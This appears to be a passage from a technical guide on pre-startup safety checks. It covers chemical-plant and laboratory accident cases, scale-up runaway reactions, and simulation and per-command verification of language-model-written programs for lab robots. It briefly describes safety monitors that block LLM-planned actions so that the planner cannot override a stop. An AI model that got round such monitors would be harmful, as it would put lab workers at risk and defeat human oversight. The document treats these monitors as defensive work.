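To cover restarts that the trigger misses, a plant can base the trigger on what people have physically done. For example, it could require a check whenever someone has opened a vessel, even if no drawing has changed. But this will add many more checks, most of which will find nothing, and people who sign the same form every day may stop looking. A laboratory that chooses its own trigger will have the same problem if it asks someone to approve every small change to a robot program. The best compromise is probably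 a short, specific check, such as counting the tools, after routine work and a full review after a design change.

### What accident reports cannot measure

All three explosions followed a missing or inadequate check, but this does not show how much risk a good check removes. If reviews made no difference and nine in ten startups had weak ones, three accidents chosen at random would all have followed weak reviews 73% of the time. If reviews made no difference and only one in ten startups had weak ones, the chance would be one in 1,000, so the same three accidents would be strong evidence that weak reviews are dangerous. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how common weak reviews are at plants that start up without trouble, which accident investigators rarely have a reason to visit. The three accidents are also not a random sample, because people who write about reviews tend to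 choose accidents in which a review failed.

The effect of a poor review is also hard to separate from a plant's other problems. Bayer's operators had too little training on the new control system, and many were working 60 to 70 hours a week. If a plant's review is careless, its maintenance and written procedures probably are too, so fixing only the review might prevent fewer accidents than these cases suggest. Hindsight also makes the review's effect harder to judge, because investigators already know which valve mattered, while a reviewer before startup has hundreds to check.

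The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations. It also cites a 2010 study in which startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events accounted for half of the incidents at refineries. Both figures support caution during startups, but neither separates startups that had a review from those that did not. The first is also based on a publication from 1992, the year OSHA issued its rule, so it can hardly reflect the rule's effect. None of the agency's reports on the three accidents gives a rate at which reviews catch faults or prevent accidents.

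Plants could collect some of the missing data themselves. Every walk-down produces a list of faults, and a company that kept those lists could work out how often its reviews found a closed valve or a missing lock before chemicals entered the equipment. It could estimate how much the reviews missed by having a second team inspect a random sample of equipment after the first team had signed off.

The accident reports are much better evidence of how a particular fault gets past a particular check. One case is enough to show that managers can approve a form with blanks in it, or that a person shining a flashlight through the manway can miss something in a drum. Dow's search for similar faults after the explosion is also a small example of a check that worked. The company looked for other pipes in the unit that needed nitrogen and found two without it. It removed one and sealed off the other from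 the ethylene oxide. Neither had caused an accident, so without the search they would probably not have appeared in any report.

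## Trial runs with harmless materials and small quantities

Bayer's staff skipped a run with clean solvent that was meant to come before any methomyl entered the vessel. Such a run tests the full-size equipment without the most dangerous ingredient, so mistakes do less harm, but it doesn't test the chemistry. A laboratory or plant can also limit the harm by using much less of every ingredient. This does test the chemistry, but usually in a different vessel.

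### Water in place of the process chemicals

*Operating Procedures*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a typical order of work for a new plant. Staff first trace all the pipework and check that the vessels are clean and empty. They test the alarms and automatic trips, and confirm that each signal reaches the control computer. Then they flush the lines with water, check the pumps and heat exchangers, calibrate the instruments, and work through the startup and shutdown procedures. Finally, they run trials with chemicals, following the standard procedures under simulated live conditions.

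A trial run with water reveals mechanical faults. A badly tightened joint drips, a metal plate left in a pipe stops the flow, and a pump wired backwards moves hardly any water. Operators can also practise the sequence of valves when a mistake would only spill water.

But a water run tests only the parts that the water reaches. In the earlier example, a hand-operated valve was left closed beneath the vessel's relief valve. Nothing flows through that line until the vessel reaches 10 bar, so the plant could run on water for a week without anyone noticing the closed valve, which a person doing a walk-down would see in a minute.

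A trial run with water barely tests the cooling system, because water gives off no reaction heat. Engineers can partly compensate by heating the water and timing how quickly the jacket (the outer shell that carries coolant) cools it, which shows how much heat the jacket can remove. They still need to find out how much heat the reaction produces. A thick syrup will flow more slowly than water and put more load on the pump, and a solvent may damage a gasket that water would not. A leak too small to drip during a water trial may be dangerous once the pipe contains a toxic gas.

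Water left in the equipment can itself become a hazard. HSE advises drying the equipment thoroughly, normally by blowing dry air through it, before adding any chemical that is incompatible with water.

### Dye and a balance on a liquid handler

A liquid handler can run its program on water too. This shows whether the pipette reaches every well, picks up its tips and does the steps in the right order. Water in a small well is hard to see, so it helps to add food colouring or weigh the plate.

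Weighing the plate and adding dye catch different errors. In the PCR plate experiment, each of the four wells should end up with 40 µL. A microlitre of water weighs about a milligram, so the plate should gain 160 mg. If someone had doubled the template volume to 10 µL, the plate would gain 170 mg, and a good laboratory balance would easily show the difference. But if the program had put the template into the control wells and the extra water into the test wells, the plate would still gain 160 mg. To catch that error, the technician could put blue dye in the template's source well and check which two wells turn blue.

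Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling*, used water and dye to test a $1,400 liquid handler that they built from a 3D printer. They weighed nine or ten deliveries at each volume over three days. The average was within 2% of the intended volume from 200 to 1,000 µL, but the standard deviation of individual deliveries ranged from 1.1% to 4.5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.5% means that about one delivery in three differs from the average by more than 4.5%. A technician who weighed ten deliveries together would miss this variation. The smallest volume they tested was 40 times the 5 µL transfers in the plate experiment, and small transfers are usually harder to get right.

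Measuring the dye with a camera was less precise. When the team filled ten wells from a single batch of colour, the wells differed by an average of 2.8 to 3.6 units on a standard colour scale in the evening, and by 4.2 to 5.0 for blue and orange in daylight. All of these differences exceeded the team's 1.1-unit tolerance for matching grass green. Dye is therefore very useful for finding a clear well that should be blue, but a slightly paler blue might mean either a low volume or a change in the light.

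Ayeche and colleagues caution that their results with food colouring do not show that the method would work for coatings, textiles or cosmetics. In biology, too, a trial with water may not predict how the real liquid will behave. Enzymes usually come in glycerol, which is much thicker than water, so a pipette that draws water accurately may take up too little enzyme solution at the same speed. Volatile solvents tend to drip from the tip. Weighing a few deliveries of the real liquid, or of a harmless one with a similar thickness, is a better check of volume than weighing water, but it does not show whether a DNA-copying reaction will work.

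### Practice with harmless organisms

Before people work with a dangerous pathogen in a high-containment laboratory, they can rehearse the procedure with a harmless microbe. They wear the same gloves and suits, work in the same cabinets and remove waste by the same route. The microbe has an advantage over dye because it multiplies. If a supervisor swabs the bench and the trainee's gloves afterwards and incubates the swabs, a splash that nobody saw can grow into a visible colony.

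A rehearsal with a harmless substitute tests handling, the order of steps and whether staff can reach what they need. But the substitute may grow faster than the pathogen, survive for less time on surfaces or die more easily in disinfectant. Bacterial spores, for example, are much harder to kill than growing cells. If the pathogen forms spores and the substitute does not, clean swabs show that the trainee wiped the right surfaces but not that the disinfectant will work on the pathogen. The rehearsal also does not show how infectious the pathogen is, so the laboratory needs other evidence for that.

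### Why a safe small batch can become a dangerous large one

A small trial with the real chemicals avoids the problems of a substitute, but it changes the balance between heating and cooling. Every litre of a reacting mixture produces heat, while the heat leaves through the vessel's surface, according to HSE's leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*.

If a chemist scales up to a vessel of the same shape with every length *k* times longer, the surface area grows by a factor of *k*² and the volume by a factor of *k*³, so each litre has 1/*k* as much area to cool it. For example, going from 1 litre to 1,000 litres makes every length 10 times longer and leaves each litre with a tenth of the cooling area.

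A cooling jacket removes heat at a rate of *U* × *A* × Δ*T*, where *A* is its area, Δ*T* is how much colder the coolant is than the mixture, and *U* measures how easily heat passes through the wall. In a worked example, Fauske & Associates, a process-safety company, uses a *U* of 300 watts per square metre per degree for glass-lined steel. The table applies that value to two cube-shaped vessels cooled on their four sides. The reaction produces 60 watts per litre, and its rate doubles with every 10°C rise, a common rule of thumb.

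| | 1 litre | 1,000 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled area | 0.04 m² | 4 m² |
| Cooled area per litre | 400 cm² | 40 cm² |
| Heat produced | 60 W | 60,000 W |
| Coolant must be colder by | 5°C | 50°C |
| Heat produced if the mixture warms by 10°C | 120 W | 120,000 W |
| Heat removed if the mixture warms by 10°C | 180 W | 72,000 W |

The large vessel needs much colder coolant, but the last two rows show a worse problem. If the small batch gets 10°C too hot, the jacket removes heat faster than the reaction produces it, and the temperature comes back down. In the large vessel, the same disturbance makes the reaction produce heat much faster than the jacket can remove it. The mixture gets hotter, reacts faster and gets hotter still, which is a thermal runaway. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, heat removal increases linearly with temperature, while heat production increases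 exponentially.

So a chemist could run this reaction in a 1-litre flask a hundred times, see it recover from every disturbance, and conclude that it is stable, though the trials show this only for that size. Runaways are still a danger in industry. In May, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) published its final report on one that killed two workers at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky.

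### T2 Laboratories, 2007: 110 small batches

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a reactor of about 9,300 litres. On 19 December 2007 the reactor exploded with the force of about 640 kg of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor in 2000 and 2001.

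Those tests showed that the recipe worked and how much product it could yield. The mixture caused no problems up to 193°C, the highest temperature the chemist reported reaching. The small reactor never needed cooling and sometimes needed extra heat.

The tests did not show how much cooling a full batch would need. In January 2004, T2's first production batch gave off unexpected heat in the first step, so the company added cooling to that step and continued. The reaction ran away in the fifth batch, and the tenth also overheated. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it never isolated the cause. After the eleventh, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005 it made the batches a third larger, and investigators found no record of further analysis.

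The tests also missed a second reaction. In the first step, molten sodium was supposed to react with one of the other ingredients at about 177°C. Above 199°C, sodium also reacts with the solvent, much more violently, and this reaction destroyed the plant. The chemist's hottest test stopped about 6°C short of that temperature. T2's owners were probably unaware of the second reaction.

After the explosion, investigators commissioned 12 laboratory tests. The equipment was designed to lose very little heat through its walls, so that a small sample would heat up as if it were in the middle of a large vessel. In open containers, some of the liquid evaporated and cooled the rest, which made the second reaction milder. In two tests of T2's normal recipe in sealed containers, the temperature rose at up to 1,300°C per minute and the containers burst. Each container held 116 millilitres, about a ninth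 as much as the chemist's reactor. The way the chemist ran T2's tests had hidden the danger, and a larger version of the same test might also have hidden it.

T2 had known for almost four years that its large reactor needed cooling, and the explosion happened on its 175th full-size batch, so scaling up alone does not explain it. Investigators concluded that the cooling failed that day, probably because of a fault such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, and the system had no backup. Earlier batches had shown that the process could work with cooling, but they were poor evidence of what would happen without it. Finding that out required a deliberate test in a small sealed container inside a strong protective one.

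The results would also have changed the design. T2's reactor had a rupture disc that burst at about 28 bar. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that a relief device of any size set at that pressure was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction began. A disc of the same size set at about 5 bar would probably have let the mixture boil off during the first reaction, removing heat and reactants.

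### Texas Tech, 2010: a hundred times the limit

A research group at Texas Tech University made and tested new explosive compounds. As a safety measure, its two lead researchers had told some students to make no more than 100 milligrams at a time. On 7 January 2010, about half of a batch of roughly 10 grams exploded, and a graduate student lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury.

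According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the student and a first-year colleague had been making batches of 50 to 300 milligrams for about a month, some of them up to three times the 100-milligram limit. One batch was too small for all the tests they wanted to run, and they worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make enough for every test at once. They did not consult the lead researchers, and no written policy required them to. The new batch was an estimated 10 grams, but nobody weighed it.

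The students also had apparent evidence that this was safe. Small samples wet with water or the solvent hexane had not ignited or exploded on impact, and they assumed wetting would also make a larger quantity safe. The injured student put about half the batch in a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps, then took off their goggles and walked away. The powder detonated when the student came back to stir it once more.

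The heat-scaling rule doesn't help much here because the explosion released its energy too quickly for cooling to matter. A hundred times as much of the same explosive can release about a hundred times as much energy, so a limit on quantity makes an explosion easier to survive, though no less likely, even when nobody knows exactly what sets the compound off. The small wet samples were evidence only about the likelihood of an explosion at those quantities. By scaling up to 10 grams, the students relied on that evidence outside the range they had tested and gave up the protection of the limit.

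Accounts differ on whether the students knew about the 100-milligram limit. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) reports that their adviser had told them to make no more than that. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that none of the students it interviewed, including those directly involved, knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They understood only that batches should be very small, which to them meant 200 or 300 milligrams. Nobody had written the limit down, and both accounts could be partly right, since people can hear a number once and remember it as a rough guide.

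The group had a warning about three years before the 2010 explosion, when a student confused two units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A lead researcher found out at a group meeting and immediately divided it into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported it outside the research groups. After the explosion, a safety board for the wider research programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's lead researchers chose 50 milligrams, and this time the university recorded the limit.

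### When a trial counts as evidence for the full run

A successful trial is good evidence for the full run if both use the same program or manual procedure, the equipment is in the same state, and a known rule accounts for any difference in scale or material.

MFG Chemical, in Dalton, Georgia, changed its procedure between trial and production. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2006) found that the company had run three trials in a 114-litre reactor before its first production batch of a chemical used to make rubber. In the first two, staff added a reactive powder in small portions and left out the catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. In the third, they added all the main ingredients and the catalyst at once and kept the mixture below 10°C, which was easy at that size. For production they used a reactor of about 15,000 litres, again added everything at once, and set no temperature limit.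 The reaction went out of control and released toxic vapour, and 154 people needed decontamination and treatment.

None of the three trials was a rehearsal of that procedure, though the third came closest. If someone had measured how much heat the jacket removed in that trial, an engineer could have worked out that the production reactor's cooling was inadequate. The production reactor held about 130 times as much, so if the two reactors had the same shape, each litre had only about a fifth of the cooling area. MFG calculated the cooling only for a later step, in which it planned to neutralise the acid.

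Robot programs can change in less obvious ways after a trial. If a technician rehearses with water and then slows the pipette down for a thick enzyme mix, the robot will run a version of the program that hasn't been tested. The technician should repeat at least the changed steps, using a liquid about as thick as the mix.

The equipment's state is harder to preserve because the trial itself alters it. After a water run, someone drains the vessel, opens vents, dries the pipes and may leave a valve in the wrong position. After a dye run, someone clears the deck and loads fresh plates by hand, so a plate that faced the right way in the rehearsal may go in backwards for the experiment. Someone has to check the valve positions or the deck again just before the real run. A camera pointed at the dispensing can help with faults that arise during the run.

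Some rules for scaling up are well established. For example, cooling area per litre can be calculated from geometry if the jackets cover the same proportion of each vessel and the stirring is equally good. Where a rule is less certain, the safest approach is to increase the quantity in stages and predict the result of each one. In the worked example above, the coolant had to be 5°C colder than the mixture at 1 litre, so at 10 litres it should need to be about 11°C colder. If the difference turns out to be 20°C, something else has changed, perhaps the mixing, and the chemist can stop while the batch is still small enough to cool.

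Even a modest increase in batch size can take a process outside its tested range. In 2006, a runaway reaction killed a worker at Synthron, a chemical company in North Carolina. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the batch was only about 12% larger than normal. Robotic laboratories can make far larger increases because they often work in tiny wells. Scaling a recipe from a 0.1-millilitre well to 100 millilitres in a flask increases the volume a thousandfold. If the containers have the same shape, the flask has a tenth of the cooling area per millilitre.

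## Simulated runs before the robot moves

A trial with water or dye occupies the robot, uses up tips and plates, and leaves a deck to clear. A simulated run avoids this, but it tests only what the software models, which varies widely between simulators.

| What the simulator models | Input | Test | Output | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program syntax and device interface | The program and a list of the commands each device accepts | Does every command exist, with all its settings? | The command that breaks a rule | A valid command at the wrong moment |
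| Volumes, tips and positions | The program and a record of what is on the deck | Is there enough liquid, space and tips for each step? | The step where a well would run dry or overflow | A well that holds less than the record states |
| Geometry and collisions | The program and 3D models of the robots, plates and devices | Can the robots make every movement without hitting anything? | The objects that would collide, and when | A wrong volume |
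| Chemistry or biology | Quantities, temperatures and equations for known processes | How do temperature and concentrations change? | The predicted product over time | A reaction that nobody entered |

Most real systems combine two or more of these.

### Syntax and running totals

According to Hsu and colleagues, PRISM's control software, MADSci, starts with the simplest test, checking that each command names a robot the laboratory has, that the robot can perform the action, and that the settings are as expected. If a language model told the plate sealer to peel a plate, MADSci would reject the file. But it would accept an "open" command that came one step too late, because the command itself is valid.

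The simulator's software version also matters, since an older version might accept a command that the robot now handles differently. Bai and colleagues had an agent running on GPT-6 Astra write the liquid-handling program for their quantum-dot plate. The agent ran the program in an Opentrons simulator that matched the robot's software version and checked the program against the available water and tips. The real robot then completed all 236 commands.

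The software checks volumes by keeping a running total for each well. For each transfer, it subtracts liquid from one well and adds it to another. In the PCR plate experiment, the two test wells need 5 µL of template each. If the template's source well is recorded as holding only 8 µL, the simulated run stops at the second transfer, when 3 µL remain. But if the operator loads 8 µL and enters 20, the simulated run passes and the real pipette draws air on the second transfer.

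A ledger is more useful if it carries over from one run to the next. The program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the plate experiment uses 24 tips per run, so a full rack of 96 lasts for four runs. A simulator that started every run with a full rack would also pass the fifth run, even though the real rack would be empty.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes VERID, whose controller must simulate each block of commands on a copy of the digital twin's current state. VERID keeps its ledger between runs, and each simulation starts with the volumes, tips and positions that earlier blocks left behind. The simulation fast-forwards through incubations and can catch a transfer into a plate with its lid on, an overflowing well or an empty tip rack.

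VERID also checks some geometry. In one test, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon tried to lower eight pipette channels into a trough at once. The channels span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. Someone reading the code could easily have missed a difference of less than a millimetre. The agent changed its program to mix the trough with seven channels and then sample with four at a time, and this version passed.

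The new version produced bad data because mixing coated the inside of seven tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the wells. Those wells received about 4.9 µL (41%) more dye than the intended 12 µL. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so its channel looked faulty. To find the cause, the agent repeated the mixing with channel 1 dry instead of channel 8, and the low reading moved to channel 1. VERID's simulator could not have predicted the error because its ledger did not include dye that clings to the inside of a tip.

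The ledger also missed poor mixing. In another VERID test, the agent tried to halve the concentration of several dyes 11 times in a row. The pipette tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so for most of the dyes each step carried forward about 69% of the dye instead of 50%. At that rate, the last well would have about 1/60 of the starting concentration instead of 1/2,048. The agent suspected poor mixing from the measurements, and a person found the cause in video taken from the side of the plate. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing up and down brought each step close to 50%. VERID's simulator had passed the original program, and the fault appeared only in the physical run with dye.

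### Collisions and repairs in PRISM

PRISM's digital twin models geometry in much more detail. Hsu and colleagues built it from design models of the robots, measured the joints on the real machines, and placed the simulated robots in matching positions. They replaced only the part of MADSci that communicates with each device, so the same control software runs the simulation and the laboratory. A problem in how that software handles a program should appear in both.

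The simulator ignores expected contact, such as a gripper touching the plate it is picking up, and reports any other collision. It also reports an error if the arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, tries to put down a plate it isn't holding, or can't reach a position. The run stops at the first error, which the simulator describes in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first program failed at the sixth command, when the plate collided with the thermocycler. The error message named both objects and included a request for a corrected version of the whole file.

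Sonnet's program included a command to open the thermocycler, but only after the arm had tried to put the plate inside. Five models failed to open the thermocycler and plate reader in time. Four of them gave the commands too late at both devices, and Claude Opus 4.1 omitted both commands. Every model's instructions had stated that both devices must be open before a plate goes in. A check that only counted the "open" commands would have passed four of the five faulty programs.

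The models needed between one and three simulated runs to produce a program that passed.

| Model | Simulated runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | The first program passed |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | One error message led the model to fix both devices |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | The model fixed only the device in each message |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | The model added new errors, then passed without the peeling step |

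Newer models have replaced these six from 2025, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often a current model would make the same mistakes. But VERID's agent, which ran on a 2026 model, still proposed a movement that could not work, so simulation remains useful.

A newer model would not fix the problem with the peeling step, however, because the problem is in the simulator. Peeling was step 10 of the written plan, but PRISM's simulator did not check whether the plate reader received an unsealed plate, so any program without the step would pass. A fairly simple fix would be for the simulator to record whether each plate has a seal and report an error if a sealed one enters the reader. But someone has to think of that rule first, and the next assay may need a different one.

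Hsu and colleagues also tried Cell Painting, a method that stains different parts of a cell so that they can be distinguished under a microscope. All six models wrote a program that passed on the first attempt, probably because this workflow needed less coordination between robots. But the programs set "room temperature" at different values, from 22 to 25°C. They also differed when the plan called for storing a sealed plate at 4°C indefinitely. Five models left the plate out of the incubator and added a note asking the researcher to arrange storage, while GPT-5 put it in the incubator for 24 hours and added a note about changing the time. A simulator that checks movements can accept all of these choices, even though a plate could sit at the wrong temperature if nobody reads the note.

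#### Self-review without simulation

Hsu and colleagues turned the simulation off to test whether a model could catch its own mistakes. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the plan that left two plates in a plate reader that holds one, and asked it to review its program.

In the first review, the model detected the conflict and moved the first plate to the exchange position, where the arm sets plates down between devices. This blocked the second plate, which had to pass through the same position. In the second review, the model detected this and sent the first plate back to the liquid handler. After a third review, it labeled the program correct. But the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices, and some transfers had the plate turned the wrong way, which would have caused more collisions.

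The model was fairly good at finding conflicts in the order of events but missed physical conflicts that the simulator would have caught. The test covered only one model and one program, and its plan was harder than the one in the main test, so it does not show how much simulation would help a current model.

#### From the twin to the real plate

The team then ran a program from PRISM on the real robots. The test wells glowed, the control wells stayed dark, and the readings were consistent with those from the same experiment done by hand. This is good evidence that the twin was accurate enough for that program. The arm moved only between preset positions, so Hsu and colleagues did not try to make the twin match the laboratory's layout exactly. The simulated run would still pass if someone moved a real plate holder by a few millimetres.

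Bai and colleagues had a robot load a plate into the drawer of an instrument that separates chemicals, with as little as 0.19 mm of clearance on each side. Their digital twin showed that fully opening the gripper would drive a finger into the drawer's front panel, so the agent opened each finger by only 1 mm. But the team learned from physical trials that the magnets meant to pull the drawer open would let go too early.

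### Heat and chemical reactions

None of the simulations so far would show whether a reaction works. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that adds heat and simple reaction chemistry to the movements of robots, liquids and powders. The user enters each reaction, the temperature range in which it can happen, and the numbers that determine its speed.

In one example, a simulated robot places a beaker of ethanol and hydroiodic acid on a hot plate after about 8 seconds. The mixture warms, and the reaction starts at 11.4 seconds. It continues for about 27 minutes, until the mixture has cooled below 30°C, the user's lower limit. If a program left out the command to turn on the heater, the mixture would never get warm enough to react, and the simulation would yield no product. The simulator can therefore catch a missing step even when it does not cause a collision.

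The predicted amounts are less reliable. MATTERIX uses the Arrhenius equation to calculate how fast a reaction goes at each temperature:

*k* = *A* × exp(−*E* / *RT*)

Here *k* is the rate constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is the gas constant. *E* is the energy barrier the molecules must overcome, and *A* sets the overall scale. Chemists estimate *A* and *E* from experience, and a poor estimate can cause large errors. Suppose a chemist measures the rate correctly at 25°C but estimates *E* at 50 kilojoules per mole when it is really 80. The simulator will predict that the reaction is 11 times as fast at 65°C as at 25°C, when it is really about 45 times as fast.

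Darvish and colleagues also compared a simulated reaction with a real one. A robot poured hydrogen peroxide into an iodide solution, which turned dark blue as iodine formed. The reaction went faster in the simulation than in the beaker. The researchers describe the predicted concentrations as a rough confirmation that the expected reaction has happened, which is reasonable.

MATTERIX would be a poor check for the runaway reactions described earlier. Its heat equations cover the heater, contact between objects and losses to the air, but not heat released by the reaction itself, and it does not simulate gases in reactions. Even a better simulator could include only the reactions someone had entered, so it would probably not have revealed the second reaction in T2's reactor to the owners.

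A model can be much more accurate if the laboratory calibrates it for a narrow task. Bai and colleagues measured how liquid moved through a flow reactor's tubing and used the results to predict when liquid would arrive downstream. In 12 further tests, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, the predictions were within 1.4 seconds of the actual arrival times. These tests used a solvent with the reactor's lamp off, so they were good evidence about flow timing but not about the reaction.

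Biological problems are even harder to catch in simulation. PRISM does not simulate biological processes, and the VERID tests used only dye and water, so a program that moves every plate correctly but kills the cells could pass either simulator.

### How often a simulated pass holds up

In MATTERIX, a workflow first has to succeed in the digital twin. Before the real run, a camera finds the objects on the bench and the software moves their simulated copies to match. The simulated robot then performs the task in small steps, and the real robot follows after each step. If the force on the real robot exceeds a set limit, the task stops. A laboratory can also run the tested workflow directly, without the twin.

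With the twin running, the real robot picked up a beaker and placed it on a hot plate in 9 of 12 attempts, and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. Darvish and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to errors in locating objects and differences between the real objects and their models. In one case, the real pour succeeded but the simulated beaker fell off the table, because the simulated table was the wrong size.

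The average pour was almost the same, 61 mL in the simulation and 60 mL in reality. But the real pours varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.9 mL compared with 4.4 mL. A beaker with just enough room for the simulated pours might therefore overflow in the laboratory.

Repeating the simulation with small random errors is one way to allow for such variation. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) describes an arena of small wheeled robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology that outside researchers could program over the internet. Before running a program on the robots, the server simulated it 50 times, with random errors in the robots' movements, starting positions and camera readings. If a program causes a collision in 5% of runs, 50 simulations have about a 92% chance of showing at least one, compared with 5% for a single simulation.

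The server then calculated a safety score:

*S* = 1 − *D* / *D*max

*D* is the estimated damage, based on the energy that robots lose in collisions, and *D*max is the maximum allowed. A program with no collisions scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0. Each robot also had its own score. The method uses the average over the runs, which can hide a rare but serious crash. If one run in 50 caused ten times the allowed damage and the others caused none, the program would still score 0.8.

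By default, live collision-avoidance software changed any command that was about to cause a crash. A program could control the robots directly, without this software, only if all its scores were positive. A laboratory could similarly require closer supervision for a program that does badly in simulation, instead of always refusing to run it.

Pickem and colleagues also compared a simulated robot with a real one following the same route. Their paths differed by 5 mm on average, which is small for an arena more than a metre wide. But the measure uses the distance from each real position to the nearest point anywhere on the simulated path, so it does not account for timing. A robot that followed the right path two seconds late would score well and could still hit another robot at a crossing.

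A more direct test is to repeat simulated runs on real equipment and compare the safety results. *SafeLab* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory tasks for testing robots, includes 50 such comparisons, and the simulated and real results agreed in 43 of them (86%). The seven disagreements could be harmless false alarms or, more seriously, accidents that the simulation missed, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to judge a safety check.

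*SafeLab* also found that robots often completed tasks unsafely, for example by spilling liquid on the way. In each of three areas, including liquid handling, the rate of safe success was more than 30 percentage points below the overall success rate. A simulator that checks only whether the plate or beaker reached the right place would pass those unsafe runs.

### Simulating before or after approval

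Simulation often leads to changes in a program. Because PRISM's language model rewrites the whole file after each error, a repair to the thermocycler steps could also change the plate reader's settings. If reviewers approved the file before the simulation, the version that passes after these rewrites is not the one they approved.

Even a repair that looks mechanical can change the experiment. In VERID's dye test, switching from eight channels to seven for mixing the trough left seven wells with far more dye than the eighth. If reviewers had approved the eight-channel version, a busy reviewer might have considered the switch a detail, because it did not change the amount of dye the program was meant to deliver.

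PRISM avoids this problem because the human review comes after the simulation. The researcher sees the result of every repair and does not waste time on programs that cannot run. The main weakness is that someone can still edit the file or rearrange the deck after the review. A reviewer may also read less carefully after seeing that the program has passed. That would have been a mistake in the PRISM test, where it was a researcher who noticed the missing peeling step.

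A laboratory has good reasons to seek approval before simulating, especially if the experiment is hazardous and the reviewers may refuse it altogether. A later simulation can also use more recent information about the deck. But every repair to the program should then go back to the reviewers. This can be slow, so a laboratory may be tempted to let the language model fix the program and carry on.

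Bai and colleagues used a version of this order for their quantum-dot experiment. A person approved the proposed plan, and the agent then wrote the program and simulated it. The agent recorded a digest of the final file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The software controlling the robot would refuse a file with a different digest. This ensured that the robot ran the file the agent had tested, but not that the file matched the plan, because the agent had written the program after the approval. Bai and colleagues do not describe anyone reading the finished program.

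The safest order is to simulate both before and after approval. The laboratory repairs the program in simulation, has someone approve the exact version that passed, and records its digest. Just before the run, it simulates the same file again with the latest record of the deck. This second simulation should only be able to pass or stop the program. If the program needs repair, it goes back for approval.

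VERID comes close to this. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the script that passed the virtual run, and the system tests the script again against the twin's current state before sending it to the robot. If another experiment has used up the tips in the meantime, the second test should stop the run. Repeating the test takes little time in VERID because the simulation skips the waiting periods. It would take longer in PRISM, where the simulated robots move at normal speed.

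Sending every repair back for approval could still become tedious. Reviewers could agree in advance to exempt some changes, such as a different route for the arm between the same two devices. They should be cautious about exempting changes to how the liquid is handled, even if the volumes in the program stay the same.

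## Checking each command and its physical effect

A simulation finishes before the robot moves, so it cannot show whether a door actually opens during the physical run. To find that out, a laboratory has to check its equipment before and after each command.

*RoboAuto* (2026) gives an example of what can happen without this check. A robot had to turn on a stove and put a pan on it. Its program lowered the gripper towards the knob, closed it and turned the wrist by 90 degrees, and repeated this routine five times. The gripper was about 13 cm high and the knob less than 2 cm, so the robot was turning its wrist in mid-air. The program then moved on to the pan without checking whether the burner had come on. Another program measured how red the burner looked before picking up the pan, and it succeeded in 92% of test scenes.

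Better language models have not removed the problem. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control simulated robots. The models scored 86% to 99% on following instructions but only 39% to 47% on general manipulation, which included pouring, scooping and opening doors. The team's control software separately records what the model proposed, what command went to the robot and what the robot did, because a valid command does not show that the robot finished the job.

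### The loop around each command

A full check of this kind is a loop:

1. Software intercepts a command on its way to a device.
2. It tests the command's preconditions against a record of the laboratory's current state.
3. It predicts the state that the command should produce.
4. The device carries out the command.
5. The software reads the actual state of the devices.
6. If the actual state differs from the prediction, the run stops. Otherwise the actual state becomes the current state, and the loop starts again with the next command.

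Testing preconditions can prevent damage because the device hasn't moved yet. Comparing the states after the command runs can only limit damage, but it catches reasonable commands that didn't work.

Some systems check much less before sending a command. *PUDA* (2026) describes laboratory software in which an AI agent picks commands from a fixed list and cannot rewrite the code that drives the devices. The software can check that the protocol has the right structure and that each command exists. It leaves device-specific limits, such as a maximum temperature, to the device's driver, interlocks, laboratory procedures or a human reviewer.

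A command can pass every format check and still do the wrong thing. For example, the software that connects a program to a robot might swap two axes, or open the gripper when the program asks it to close. Zhu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, looked for such errors by learning how a robot's state normally changes after each action. With the alarm set to go off on 2.5% of correct data, their best method caught 65.7% of the mismatches and the simplest caught 46.1%. These tests used recorded data, so they do not show how well the method would work on a live robot.

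Stopping a run also needs a rule, because the planning software may propose another action afterward. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), the monitor rejects every later action once it has stopped a run, so the planning software cannot override the stop.

### RABIT and the glass door

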